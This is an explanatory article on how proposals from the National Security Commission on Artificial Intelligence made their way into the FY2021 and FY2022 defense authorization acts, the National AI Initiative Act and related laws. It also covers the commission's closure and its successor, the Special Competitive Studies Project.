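# What Congress enacted from Elise Stefanik's AI commission: the defense acts, the CHIPS and Science Act and the successor bodies

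## The commission and how its proposals reached Congress

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary federal body that advised Congress and the president on what artificial intelligence meant for national security. Congress created it in August 2018, and it closed on October 1, 2021. It had 15 members and could make recommendations but not binding rules. Many of its recommendations resemble provisions in three later laws: the National Defense Authorization Acts (NDAAs) for fiscal years 2021 and 2022, which are yearly laws on defense policy, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidized semiconductor factories and set spending targets for research.

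Elise Stefanik, a Republican who represents northern New York in the House of Representatives, proposed the commission. WAMC's *New York Republicans reckon with midterm losses, narrow Constantino victory and tirade* (2026) reports that she briefly hoped to run for governor. As of November 2026 she was still in Congress, but another Republican, Anthony Constantino, had won the election to replace her, according to the Associated Press' *Republican Anthony Constantino wins election to U.S. House in New York's 21st* (2026).

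### A dead bill and a live idea

On March 20, 2018, Stefanik, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee's panel on emerging threats, introduced H.R. 5356, a bill to set up an independent commission on AI. She told FedScoop she wanted the commission to review advances in the technology, identify the country's needs and make recommendations the government could act on (*Stefanik bill calls for commission to study AI's national security benefits*).

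Her bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018), called for a commission of 11 members. The secretary of defense would pick three, and the chairs and senior minority members of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees would pick two each. The commission could receive up to $10 million, would have to submit its first report within 180 days, and would shut down on October 1, 2020.

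House leaders referred the bill to five committees at once, because it touched on education, foreign affairs, science and commerce as well as defense. ProPublica's *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018) lists three further referrals to subcommittees, the last on May 22, and no later action. The bill died with that Congress at the end of the year. Three of its eight cosponsors were Democrats, including James Langevin of Rhode Island, who later became Stefanik's main partner in turning the commission's advice into law.

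Senators Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, and Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, introduced a broader companion bill, S. 2806, on May 9. The U.S. Senate's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018) would create a commission of 15 members and let the Commerce Department and the committees on commerce and intelligence appoint some of them. It adds displaced workers, stolen intellectual property and police use of AI to the commission's subjects, and it reserves one of the two top posts for an economist or an expert on the American economy.

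Neither bill became law on its own. By then the two chambers were working on the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, and their negotiators put a commission into it as section 1051. C4ISRNET's *How Congress wants DoD to tackle AI and machine learning in 2019* (2018) described the agreement of July 23, which gave the commission 15 members and had it meet until October 2020. The House approved the final text by 359 votes to 54 and the Senate by 87 to 10, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2019 National Defense Authorization Act (H.R. 5515)* (2019). President Trump signed it on August 13, less than five months after Stefanik introduced her bill.

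Section 1051 was not a copy of either bill. The number of members matches the Senate version, as does a role for the secretary of commerce in choosing them. The mandate is narrower than both. The commission was to consider how to advance AI "to comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States", in the words that its staff later quoted in the Federal Register's *Solicitation of Written Comments by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The subjects on the list were:

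- American competitiveness and the means of keeping a technological lead
- foreign investment and international cooperation
- research funding, education and recruitment
- the risks of military AI, including escalation and the law of armed conflict
- ethics, data standards and ways of managing the technology as it develops

The final mandate did not include Stefanik's references to economic risk and privacy protection or the Senate's reference to displaced workers. Its last clause allowed the commission to consider anything else it thought relevant to the common defense. The commissioners interpreted their mandate broadly enough that one of their first requests was for more money for civilian research.

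### Members and reports

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. He had also led the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other 13 members included senior figures from the large computing firms: Andrew Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Others came from research institutes and universities or had served in government, including Mignon Clyburn, who had spent nine years on the Federal Communications Commission. Yll Bajraktari ran the staff.

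The commission started work in March 2019 and published an interim report that November. The report was mostly diagnosis and contained nothing a legislator could put in a bill. Its seven principles and 27 preliminary judgments included the views that federal research funding had fallen behind the promise of AI and that the government should keep using export controls to protect the American and allied lead in chipmaking equipment.

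In March 2020, NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) announced that the commissioners would now publish recommendations every quarter, as they became confident of them. The commissioners wrote that holding their ideas back for a year, until the final report, would not serve the national interest. A second set, with 35 recommendations, followed in July and a third in the autumn. The final report came out in March 2021. ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* counts five reports in total.

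The original timetable would not have allowed this. Both 2018 bills set an end date of October 1, 2020, and so did the enacted law, as Inside Global Tech's *AI Update NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National* (2018) noted. After the interim report, a legal summary by Fraser-Reid still gave October 2020 as the closing date but added that Congress might extend it. Congress then amended section 1051 through the defense act for fiscal year 2020, which became law on December 20, 2019. By May 2020 the commission was citing the amended section and giving March 2021 as the deadline for its final report.

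The commission then stayed open for another seven months, to October 1, 2021. Advisory commissions often dissolve around the time they report, but this one had time to lobby for its conclusions. Bajraktari said commissioners would spend the next six months working with the White House, Congress and the Pentagon, concentrating on getting specific proposals into the next defense act, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

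### From memo to statute

The commission's first quarterly memo, from the spring of 2020, is the clearest example of how its recommendations reached Congress. The commissioners timed it for the weeks after the president's budget request, when congressional committees were drafting the bills for fiscal year 2021. Most of the memo is explanation and argument, but two appendices at the back provide a funding table and draft legislative language. The draft language mattered a good deal because a congressional office that liked a proposal did not have to work out how to write it as law.

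The commission then needed a sponsor for its proposals, preferably a member of the committee that writes the defense bill, and it had two. Democrats had won the House in 2018, so Langevin now chaired the Armed Services subcommittee that dealt with emerging technology, and Stefanik was its senior Republican. Either could offer the commission's text as an amendment, and neither party had reason to treat it as the other's project.

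Langevin and Stefanik offered the commission's recommendations as amendments at the markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill before sending it to the full chamber. The packet for July 1, 2020 (House Armed Services Committee, 2020) lists Langevin's amendment as "NSCAI Recommendations for NDAA" and Stefanik's as a package of recommendations from the commission. Both were in an en bloc group, a set of amendments that the committee takes up together. The group held more than 50 amendments, on subjects ranging from botulinum vaccines to the reflection of sunlight in the atmosphere, and few were likely to be debated individually. The House bill ended up with 11 provisions from the commission's first memo, as Langevin told the commissioners at a hearing that September (House Armed Services Committee, *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort*,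 2021).

None of the 11 was law yet. The Senate writes and passes its own defense bill, and negotiators from the two chambers settle on a single text. They can keep a provision that only one chamber has adopted, narrow it, merge it with a rival version or drop it. Both chambers must then approve the compromise, which becomes law if the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

### Why the defense act, and what it cannot do

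The main advantage of putting a proposal in the NDAA is that Congress has enacted one every year since the early 1960s, while most free-standing bills, like H.R. 5356, never become law. When President Trump vetoed the act for fiscal year 2021, the House overrode him by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13, according to All About Circuits. A member who dislikes one AI provision has to decide whether it is worth voting against the entire defense bill.

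The defense bill also offered a faster route. Stefanik's bill needed the attention of five House committees, four of which had no particular stake in it. An amendment to the defense bill could start in the Armed Services Committee, where she and Langevin had influence.

NDAA negotiators want a bill that will pass, so they tend to drop whatever might endanger it. In December 2025 they left out a proposal to override state AI laws, although Trump and leading Republicans in Congress supported it, as MeriTalk reported. The NDAA therefore best suits proposals that few people oppose. Much of the commission's first memo consisted of such proposals, including training courses, hiring rules and a change in who reports to whom at the Pentagon.

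The other limit is money. An authorization is a law that creates a program or sets a ceiling on its spending. An appropriation is a separate law, written by different committees, that supplies the money. Edwards (2018), in *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission*, reported that the defense act authorized $10 million for the commission in fiscal year 2019. The money itself had to come from an appropriations act.

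This was a serious obstacle to the commission's larger ambitions. In its first memo, the commission urged the government to double civilian AI research funding to $2 billion for fiscal year 2021, from a request of $973 million the year before. The commissioners acknowledged that their civilian proposals would require bigger agency budgets in the appropriations bills, while their defense proposals could draw on money already within the Pentagon's total. Langevin and Stefanik could not provide the $2 billion through amendments, and a program could be enacted without any money to spend.

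### Four grades of influence

A statement that Congress "adopted" the commission's recommendations can mean several different things. The sections that follow sort them into four grades:

1. Congress enacted the commission's own proposal, in its words or something close to them.
2. Congress enacted a bill that someone else had written and the commission had endorsed.
3. Congress pursued the commission's aim by a different instrument. The commission wanted a new federal agency for applied technology, for example, and Congress instead gave an existing agency a new directorate.
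4. Congress did not enact the proposal.

The grades describe what is in the statute, so a first-grade provision may still have received no appropriation.

The first two grades are hard to tell apart because a law can resemble a recommendation without resulting from it. By November 2019 the commission had received more than 200 briefings, and many of its members were already prominent in technology policy, so it was bound to pick up ideas that were also reaching Congress by other routes. For example, the commission called for doubling civilian research funding, but the president's budget, published a month before the memo, had already proposed doing so by 2022, and the commissioners cited it. If Congress had provided the money, both the commission and the administration could have claimed credit.

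The commission's influence is also hard to isolate in the case of the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers shared computing power and data. The commission recommended a task force and a pilot for it in March 2020, and the defense act for fiscal year 2021 included a provision on it, which suggests the recommendation succeeded. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* credits Stanford's own institute for AI policy and research with a leading role in shaping that legislation. Both accounts can be true, and neither shows what would have happened without the other party.

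Totals are even weaker evidence. The commission said that more than 19 of its recommendations featured in the 2021 act, but it had an interest in the result, and its count of matches does not separate proposals that began with the commission from those it came to support late.

The drafting history is better evidence. It can show whether the language first appeared in one of the commission's appendices, whether the sponsor named the commission as the source, and whether an earlier bill already contained the same idea. The committee logged the Langevin and Stefanik amendments of July 2020 under the commission's name, which supports tracing them to the commission. The same bundle included an amendment from Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, to establish a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative, but its log entry does not mention the commission.

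## The defense act for 2021 and the National AI Initiative Act

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, Public Law 116-283, contains two sets of AI provisions. The Pentagon provisions, most of them in title II, draw heavily on the commission's first memo. Division E, the National AI Initiative Act, covers civilian research and came mainly from the House Science Committee. The definitions of AI also differ. Section 233, on the Pentagon's AI center, reuses the definition from the defense act for fiscal year 2019, a five-part list that the commission's staff had also copied into their draft bill text. Division E defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set.

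### Eleven provisions in the House bill

Five of the 11 provisions that Langevin counted in the House bill were in his own amendment of July 1, 2020. One created a steering committee on emerging technology. The other four concerned the workforce: AI training for the staff who recruit technical people, unclassified offices where new hires could work while waiting for a security clearance, a trial of hiring by portfolio, and rewards for employees who took online AI courses in their own time. Stefanik's package opened with part-time research jobs in defense laboratories for professors and students.

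The two amendments appear to have started as a single package, later divided between the two sponsors. The House Armed Services Committee published them with the drafters' file names at the foot of each page, NSCAI_02A for Langevin's text and NSCAI_02B for Stefanik's.

The drafters followed the commission's appendix closely but trimmed it. For the recruiters' course, NSCAI had proposed that 20 percent of the relevant staff finish in the first year and another 10 percent each year after that, up to 80 percent. Langevin kept the schedule but left out the accompanying $2.5 million and a clause about offering the course to the Justice Department, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. The commission also wanted research jobs for professors, with at least ten positions each at the Pentagon, the Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce departments, and the intelligence agencies. Stefanik's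 text keeps the ten positions, five of them reserved for AI, but only at the Pentagon. Jurisdiction probably explains most of these changes, since the Armed Services Committee does not oversee hiring at the Commerce Department.

Counting only the amendments labeled "NSCAI" misses some of the commission's influence, because the label was not applied to every amendment that drew on its text. Jackie Speier, a California Democrat, offered a section on testing and rewarding programming skills as the military already does foreign language skills. Its heading and central idea match a draft in the commission's appendix, but the committee logged it without mentioning the commission.

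### Moving the JAIC up

The Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in June 2018 as its central AI office. The JAIC reported to the chief information officer, who oversees the department's networks and computing. The commissioners thought it should report to someone more senior. They argued that small AI projects were succeeding around the department but would not change how the military worked unless senior leaders pushed the armed services to adopt them. They cited the Strategic Capabilities Office, another Pentagon innovation office, which had at times reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. They thought this access gave the office the visibility and resources to prove its value to the services and to Congress.

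Their draft section placed the JAIC under the Secretary of Defense, who could delegate oversight only to the Deputy Secretary. A companion section required the director to be a three-star officer. The memo's recommendations on the Pentagon's organization did not include a JAIC board.

The House subcommittee had its own version in the bill by June 2020, before the July amendments. Breaking Defense's *HASC Emerging Threats Bolsters JAIC* quotes Langevin as saying that, "in line with" the commission's recommendations, the subcommittee had made the Deputy Secretary responsible for the center and set up a board of directors, with civilian and military leaders and experts from universities and companies. The commission had proposed giving the Deputy Secretary responsibility, but the board seems to have been the subcommittee's own addition.

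The final law, U.S. Congress' *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), changed both parts. Under section 232, the JAIC's director reports to the Deputy Secretary "without intervening authority" for two years from enactment. The arrangement continues after that only if the Deputy Secretary decides to continue it, at least 30 days before the period ends, and notifies the defense committees. Accounts in which the JAIC reports to the Secretary describe the commission's draft, not the law.

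Section 233 turned the board of directors into a board of advisors. The Secretary appoints its members, all from outside the department, and they meet at least once a quarter. They advise on ethics, the AI workforce and the supply of computer hardware, among other things, and had to send Congress a yearly report through 2024. They can only make recommendations, while a board that included Pentagon leaders might have been able to direct the center's work.

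Congress also gave the JAIC powers that the commission had not requested in its first memo. Section 808 let the director buy AI systems directly, up to $75 million a year. C4ISRNET's *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon's AI center* (2020) took this authority as a sign of confidence in a young office. Section 232 required the Secretary to issue regulations within 180 days that would let the director find, use and share the armed services' data and models. This access may have mattered more than the reporting line, because the center could not build much for the services without their data. Sections 231 to 236 do not include the three-star requirement.

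In 2022, before the two-year period was over, the Pentagon merged the JAIC with other data and software offices into a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, whose head also reported to the Deputy Secretary. Congress later replaced the JAIC's name in the statute with the office of the Pentagon's senior AI official and amended the section on the advisory board to match. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the successor office to the under secretary for research and engineering, ending the direct line to the Deputy Secretary that the commission had asked for.

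### Hiring, training and ethical procurement

At least ten sections of the act correspond to draft text in the commission's first memo. Most cover the same subject as the draft, but Congress narrowed the obligation.

| Proposal in the memo | Section | What Congress changed |
|---|---|---|
| JAIC reports to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary | 232 | Deputy Secretary only, for two years, renewable |
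| Review of expertise for ethical AI procurement | 235 | Defense Department only |
| Steering committee on emerging technology | 236 | Optional, without the intelligence director's office, and expired in October 2024 |
| Tests and rewards for programming skill | 241 | Kept under the commission's heading |
| AI course for recruiters | 246 | Training in best practices for a technical workforce |
| Hiring by electronic portfolio | 247 | Kept as a pilot |
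| Rewards for online AI courses | 248 | Pilot, widened to "advanced technologies" |
| Part-time jobs for professors and students | 249 | Defense laboratories only |
| Guidance on direct hiring of AI staff | 1751 | Review first, new guidance only if needed |
| National AI Research Resource | 5106 | A task force to plan it, without the pilot |

Section 1751 shows the commission's influence most clearly. Its heading, as Stanford HAI gives it, runs to more than 20 words and matches the heading in the commission's appendix word for word. It also has the same aim, which is to hold an organization's leaders accountable for the results of its civilian hiring. The commissioners had complained that personnel departments with little technical knowledge were turning away well-known programmers who lacked the right degree. They proposed having technical experts judge the applicants and using the faster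 hiring routes that the law already allowed.

Section 235 required the Defense Department to assess whether it could tell if the AI it buys has been "ethically and responsibly developed". The commission had wanted this assessment from the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. Each would examine whether it had enough ethical, legal and technical expertise to judge the AI, and whether its buying procedures required anyone to consult those experts. Congress required the assessment only from the Defense Department, within 180 days, with a briefing to the defense committees a month later. Congress also asked how to bring ethical standards into purchasing and supply chains. The section does not forbid any purchases, and the department could have met the requirement even by reporting that it had no suitable experts.

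Congress weakened the steering committee proposal more than the others before enacting it. The commissioners wanted three officials to lead the committee together: the Pentagon's deputy secretary, the second-ranking official in the office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They modeled it on an earlier panel with the same three leaders, which the Pentagon started in 2014 and dissolved in 2018. They acknowledged that the Pentagon and the intelligence office could set up a new one without Congress, but wanted a statute so that it would outlast changes of leadership. Langevin's amendment replaced the intelligence official with a Pentagon under secretary. The final text says the Secretary of Defense "may" establish the committee, and the whole section expired on October 1, 2024, so the statute did not provide the permanence the commissioners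 wanted.

### The National AI Initiative Act

Horn, who sat on both the Armed Services and Science committees, added the civilian half of the act in a 67-page amendment. The amendment arrived late, and the House bill of July 20, as printed in the Congressional Record's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020), still gives the number of divisions as four but lists five, the last of which is Horn's.

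The amendment's text came from H.R. 6216, which Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the Science Committee, and Frank Lucas, its senior Republican, had introduced on March 12, 2020. The commission's first memo is dated March 2020 but cites an article from March 29, so the commissioners finished it after the bill was public. Some of the bill's ideas go back at least to the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, S. 1558, which Senators Martin Heinrich, Rob Portman and Brian Schatz introduced in May 2019. That bill would have created a national coordination office for AI and spent $2.2 billion over five years. The commission had barely started work by then and did not publish its interim report until November.

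As enacted, the law created several bodies and programs:

- The National AI Initiative Office (section 5102), in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, is the central point of contact for federal AI activities.
- An interagency committee (section 5103) coordinates research and had two years to write a strategic plan.
- The National AI Advisory Committee (section 5104), with members from universities, industry and civil society, advises the president and the office. It has a subcommittee on police use of AI, including facial recognition.
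- Section 5201 permits the National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund AI research institutes for renewable five-year terms.
- Section 5301 tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI.

The first memo proposes a panel of experts under NIST and the NSF to brief officials each year on AI ethics. This panel overlaps with the advisory committee but would have been much smaller. The memo does not propose the coordinating office or the interagency committee. The commission also asked for another $100 million for the institutes program, which the NSF was already running. Congress gave that program a basis in statute, but neither the commission nor the Science Committee invented it.

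The commission's firmest civilian request was for roughly $1 billion more in fiscal year 2021, including $450 million for the NSF, $300 million for the Energy Department, $125 million for the National Institutes of Health, $75 million for NASA and $50 million for NIST. As evidence, it cited the NSF's record in 2018, when the agency funded $165 million of core AI research and turned away $185 million in highly rated proposals. The act authorized about $4.8 billion for the NSF, $1.15 billion for the Energy Department and $390 million for NIST over five years, but set no sums for health research or NASA. If Congress had appropriated the full amount, the total would have been about $1.3 billion a year, compared with the $32 billion a year that the commission recommended in 2021.

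The White House opened the coordinating office on January 12, 2021, eight days before President Trump's first term ended. The Commerce Department took until April 2022 to name the advisory committee's first 27 members, who delivered their first annual report in 2023. NIST published its risk framework in January 2023. By May of that year the NSF and its partners were funding 25 AI institutes.

### The National AI Research Resource

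The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the part of Division E most likely to have come from the commission. The commissioners argued that AI research was dividing into "haves" in industry and "have nots" in universities, because a leading model could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to build and companies owned the best data. They proposed a shared cloud service that would give researchers both computing power and government data that agencies had prepared for their use.

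Their draft text called for a task force under the NSF and the White House science office to write a plan within 180 days. The plan would cover who would own the resource, how it would be governed and funded, and what it would offer. An agency would then take over and run a five-year pilot, with $25 million for the first year.

Section 5106 contains only the task force, which has the same two leaders, plus four members each from government, universities and private organizations. Much of the remaining language is the commission's. According to Stanford HAI's summary, the task force had to describe how the resource would set strategic direction, make program decisions and allocate resources, which is how the commission's draft defines governance. The required features also follow the draft almost item by item, including the "user interface portal". Congress added a review of privacy, civil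 rights and civil liberties. It left out the pilot and had the task force investigate whether such a resource was feasible instead of planning a pilot.

A footnote in the commission's memo cites a similar proposal from 22 universities led by Stanford. In June 2020, Portman and Heinrich in the Senate and Anna Eshoo in the House introduced a separate bill to create a task force. Most likely, the universities and the commission promoted the same idea at the same time, the commission supplied much of the wording, and the three legislators sponsored it.

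In its January 2023 report, the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. The NSF launched a pilot on a smaller scale in January 2024, nearly four years after the commission had proposed one. The pilot relied on computing time and other contributions from federal agencies and technology companies. In September 2025 the NSF invited proposals for a center to run the resource over the longer term.

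### How many recommendations Congress adopted

The commission itself counted more than 19 adopted recommendations. The ten sections in the table account for about half of them. The rest would have to come from other parts of the first memo, from the two later memos of 2020, or from provisions that the commission supported but others had written. For instance, the act's title on semiconductors fits the commission's advice on chips but had its own sponsors.

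By a narrower count, at least ten of the 24 draft sections in the appendix to the first memo have a recognizable counterpart in the law. That is about 42 percent, if a feasibility study and an optional committee each count as a success.

The defense act for fiscal year 2019 created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission alongside the AI commission, to work out a strategy against cyberattacks. Like the AI commission, it reported in March 2020 and wrote its own bill text. The 2021 act included 25 of its 52 legislative proposals, or 48 percent, a rate close to the AI commission's. But the Solarium commission secured larger changes, above all the creation of a Senate-confirmed national cyber director in the White House. It had the advantage that four of its commissioners, including Langevin, were sitting members of Congress, while the AI commission had none.

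The Batch, an AI newsletter, gave a much higher figure, crediting the commission with recommendations in "over 190 laws". That cannot be a count of statutes. The 2021 defense act is one law, however many of its sections resemble the commission's drafts, and Congress passes only a few hundred laws in a two-year term, most of them unrelated to technology. The figure could at most describe individual recommendations or provisions.

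## The defense act for 2022, the commission's closure and its successors

In March 2021, three weeks after the commission delivered its final report, Langevin and Stefanik told a defense industry convention that they would write many of its recommendations into the next defense bill. MeriTalk reported that they named the AI workforce as a priority. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2022, Public Law 117-81, adopted several training, hiring and planning measures. It also required the Pentagon to tell Congress which of the commission's recommendations it would follow. The act left out the report's most ambitious proposals, including a new White House council and a new federal university.

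### The eleven amendments of September 2021

At its markup in September 2021, the House Armed Services Committee adopted 11 amendments that Langevin and Stefanik presented as the commission's recommendations. Langevin's press release, reproduced by Vote Smart, says they passed by voice vote but gives log numbers for only two. The committee's packets contain 11 amendments that match the release's description. All are in Langevin's name and their log numbers run from 1452 to 1476, so they are very probably the ones the release refers to. The committee's cover lists mentioned the commission in 2020 but did not in 2021.

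Three of the 11 could never have become law because they were directive report language, meaning instructions in the report that a committee publishes alongside its bill. Agencies usually comply with these instructions, since the same committee will write next year's bill. The packet from the House Armed Services Committee (2021) gives their text. One called for a briefing on GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool that uses AI to search millions of pages of policy documents. Another directed the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to review how the department recruits, trains and keeps technical staff, and cited the commission's final report as the reason.

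The third amendment concerned whether the Pentagon needed a faster kind of contract for software. Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA* described the whole package as direct recommendations of the commission, but this amendment credits a May 2019 report by Schmidt's other panel, the Defense Innovation Board. The idea did not originate with the commission, though the commission may well have repeated it.

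The other eight amendments were bill text, and six have a counterpart in the act.

| Langevin's amendment | Section of the act | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and performance measures for the Pentagon's use of AI | 226 | Kept |
| Course on emerging technology for senior civilians | 228 | Extended to generals and admirals, and compulsory within five years |
| Investment plan for the Pentagon's digital systems | 1531 | Working group added, and deadline cut from a year to 180 days |
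| Federal job categories for digital careers | 1118 | Kept |
| Chief digital recruiting officer | 909 | Kept |
| Changes to the defense science and technology strategy | 211 | Strategy written into permanent law |
| Plan to compete in the "global information environment" | No clear counterpart | |
| Warfighter Innovation Transition Project, a five-year pilot | No clear counterpart | Section 834 created a different pilot for fielding new technology |

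This is a better record than the previous year's, when Congress narrowed most of what it took from the commission. The course for senior leaders shows the difference. Langevin's text reused the commission's 2020 schedule for training recruiters, which is good evidence that the commission's drafting was still in use, but it covered only 80 percent of senior civilians. According to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* (2022), the final version gives the department two years to start instead of one but eventually makes the training mandatory for every general, admiral and senior civilian executive.

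It is hard to know who made these changes. The House and Senate skipped the usual formal negotiations, according to the National Guard Association's summary, *FY22 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021). The compromise text passed the House on December 7 and the Senate on December 15, and President Biden signed it on December 27.

### Recruiting, strategy and data

The digital recruiting officer was the most visible of the new posts. According to ETO AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 909*, part of an online archive of AI laws, the officer identifies the department's skill gaps in AI, cybersecurity and related fields, leads the effort to close them, and briefs the defense committees each year. The officer is a coordinator who can report a shortage of data scientists, but the job does not come with higher salaries to offer them.

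Filemon Vela, a Texas Democrat on the same committee, had introduced a fuller version of the commission's program as a separate bill, H.R. 4985. Vote Smart's *Vela Introduces Legislation to Advance American Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the announcement, which says the bill would enact the commission's recommendations. The section list on Bill Sponsor includes digital recruiting offices, military career fields for software and AI, two new funds for AI projects, and a requirement that the president send Congress a strategy for the global information domain within 270 days. Langevin's amendment kept the 270-day deadline but called only for a plan from the Secretary of Defense. Vela's bill did not become law, and Congress provided for one recruiting officer instead of the recruiting offices.

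Section 1118 applied to the whole government. It gave the Office of Personnel Management 270 days to create or update job categories for software development, software engineering, data science and data management. Federal agencies use job categories to classify and advertise positions, so a specialist whose work fits none of them is hard to hire at the right grade. The list omits AI, which Vela's bill had included.

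Congress first required the science and technology strategy in 2018. Langevin's amendment called for a new edition every four years, early enough to inform the National Defense Strategy, with near-term and long-term goals and more attention to ethics. Section 211 made the strategy a standing requirement, and the Pentagon published a new one in May 2023.

Two further sections dealt with matters the commission cared about but did not correspond to any of the 11 amendments. Section 227 required the Pentagon to make it easier for its offices to contract with commercial AI companies. Section 232 only required the department to study data repositories and report within 270 days on whether to go ahead with a pilot. The repositories would hold unclassified data good enough to train AI systems, which public bodies and companies could use to build tools for the department. The idea resembles the commission's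 2020 proposal to prepare government data for researchers.

### The Pentagon's duty to respond

Section 247 is the only one of these provisions that names the commission in its heading. For two years from enactment, the Secretary of Defense had to send the defense committees an annual report covering every recommendation the commission had made about the department. For each recommendation the Secretary meant to carry out, the report had to set out a plan, a timeline and any extra money or legal authority needed. For the others, it had to explain why they were inadvisable or unfeasible. The department also had to justify any claim that it was already doing the work under another name. ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247* gives the full text.

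The provision began as an amendment from Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–13* (Houlahan, 2021) used nearly the same words as section 247 for the reports but asked for briefings twice a year, which Congress reduced to one a year. Congress also dropped her requirement that the president's budget for 2023 and 2024 list the programs and funding that advanced the commission's recommendations, and had the Secretary cover funding in the briefings instead. The budget list would have been public, but the reports and briefings go to the committees, and section 247 does not require anyone to publish them.

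A duty to comply or explain is useful for a commission that is about to close, because the agency must respond even when the commission's members can no longer press for an answer. But the section did not require the Pentagon to accept any recommendation, and it covered only those about the Defense Department. Many of the largest proposals concerned the White House, the immigration system or civilian research.

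Congress used the commission's work again in the Advancing American AI Act, which it passed in December 2022 as part of the defense act for 2023. Section 7224 cites the commission by name and requires the director of the Office of Management and Budget to consider its *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of AI* when writing guidance for federal agencies. The director doesn't have to follow the document, and must also consider other sources, such as a 2020 executive order on AI in government.

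### What Congress left out

The commission wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, chaired by the vice president, to write a national technology strategy and settle disputes among science, economic and security officials. The defense act did not create one. In the autumn of 2023 Yll Bajraktari, who by then ran the commission's private successor, asked for the council again in a statement to a Senate forum on AI. *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari* paired the council with an Office of Global Competition Analysis that would study long-term technology trends and advise it. Senators Michael Bennet, Todd Young and Mark Warner had introduced a bill for such an office that June.

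The digital service academy was to be an accredited university that trained civilian technologists for government, much as West Point trains army officers. In the 2022 cycle it received only a passing mention in Langevin's request to the Comptroller General. A year later Congress created a Department of Defense Cyber and Digital Service Academy. Despite its name, it is a scholarship program that pays for students at existing universities, who then owe the Pentagon a period of work. Congress pursued the same aim by cheaper means, the third of the four grades of influence, and for one department instead of the whole government.

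The commission's immigration proposals were harder to enact. It had proposed doubling the number of employment-based green cards and offering permanent residence to people who earned science and engineering doctorates at American universities. Langevin offered a much narrower amendment on the House floor, which would have admitted essential scientists and technical experts to strengthen the defense research base. It passed by 225 votes to 187 on September 23, 2021, according to Bill Sponsor's *House Amendment 121 to House Bill 4350* (2021), but the final act left it out. Unlike the 11 committee amendments, which had passed without a recorded vote, this one had been opposed by 187 members, making it a risk to a bill that needed support from both parties. The issue was still unresolved two years later, when Bajraktari asked in his 2023 statement for a higher limit on H-1B visas, which companies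 use to hire skilled foreign workers.

### The commission closes and SCSP opens

The commission closed on October 1, 2021, before the defense act passed. ExecutiveGov (2021) reported that its vice chair, Robert Work, hoped government, industry and universities would "continue this important conversation". The commission's reports, press releases and podcasts went to the CyberCemetery, an archive of defunct government websites at the University of North Texas.

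Four days later Eric Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). He would lead it, with Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, as chief executive (Special Competitive Studies Project, 2021). The board included Work; Michèle Flournoy and Nadia Schadlow, who had held senior national security posts under Presidents Obama and Trump respectively; and Mac Thornberry, the former House Armed Services chairman for whom Congress had named the 2021 defense act.

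Much of the commission's staff also moved to SCSP. Michael Gable, the commission's chief of staff, became SCSP's executive vice president. Angela Ponmakha, the federal official responsible for the commission's compliance with advisory committee rules, became SCSP's chief of staff. *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges to Continue Its Work* (Miller, 2021) reported that Schmidt was committing personal funds. Legally, SCSP is a private foundation and a subsidiary of another private foundation, the Schmidt family's Fund for Strategic Innovation.

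SCSP's model was the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger directed. Kissinger endorsed SCSP in the announcement. SCSP covers more subjects than the commission did, with panels on foreign policy, intelligence, defense, the economy, society and future technology platforms. Its first major report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, came out in September 2022. In 2023 SCSP published papers on generative AI and on ways to regulate AI, and ran war games with the RAND Corporation about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

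In May 2024 SCSP published *Vision for Competitiveness*, which called for a national effort to reach artificial general intelligence first and for leadership in biotechnology, semiconductors, energy, advanced networks and manufacturing. It also argued that discussion of artificial general intelligence should not focus mainly on the risks. The commission had not centered its program on a race to general intelligence. In 2025 SCSP recommended a national robotics strategy to the new administration and held a summit on AI and biotechnology.

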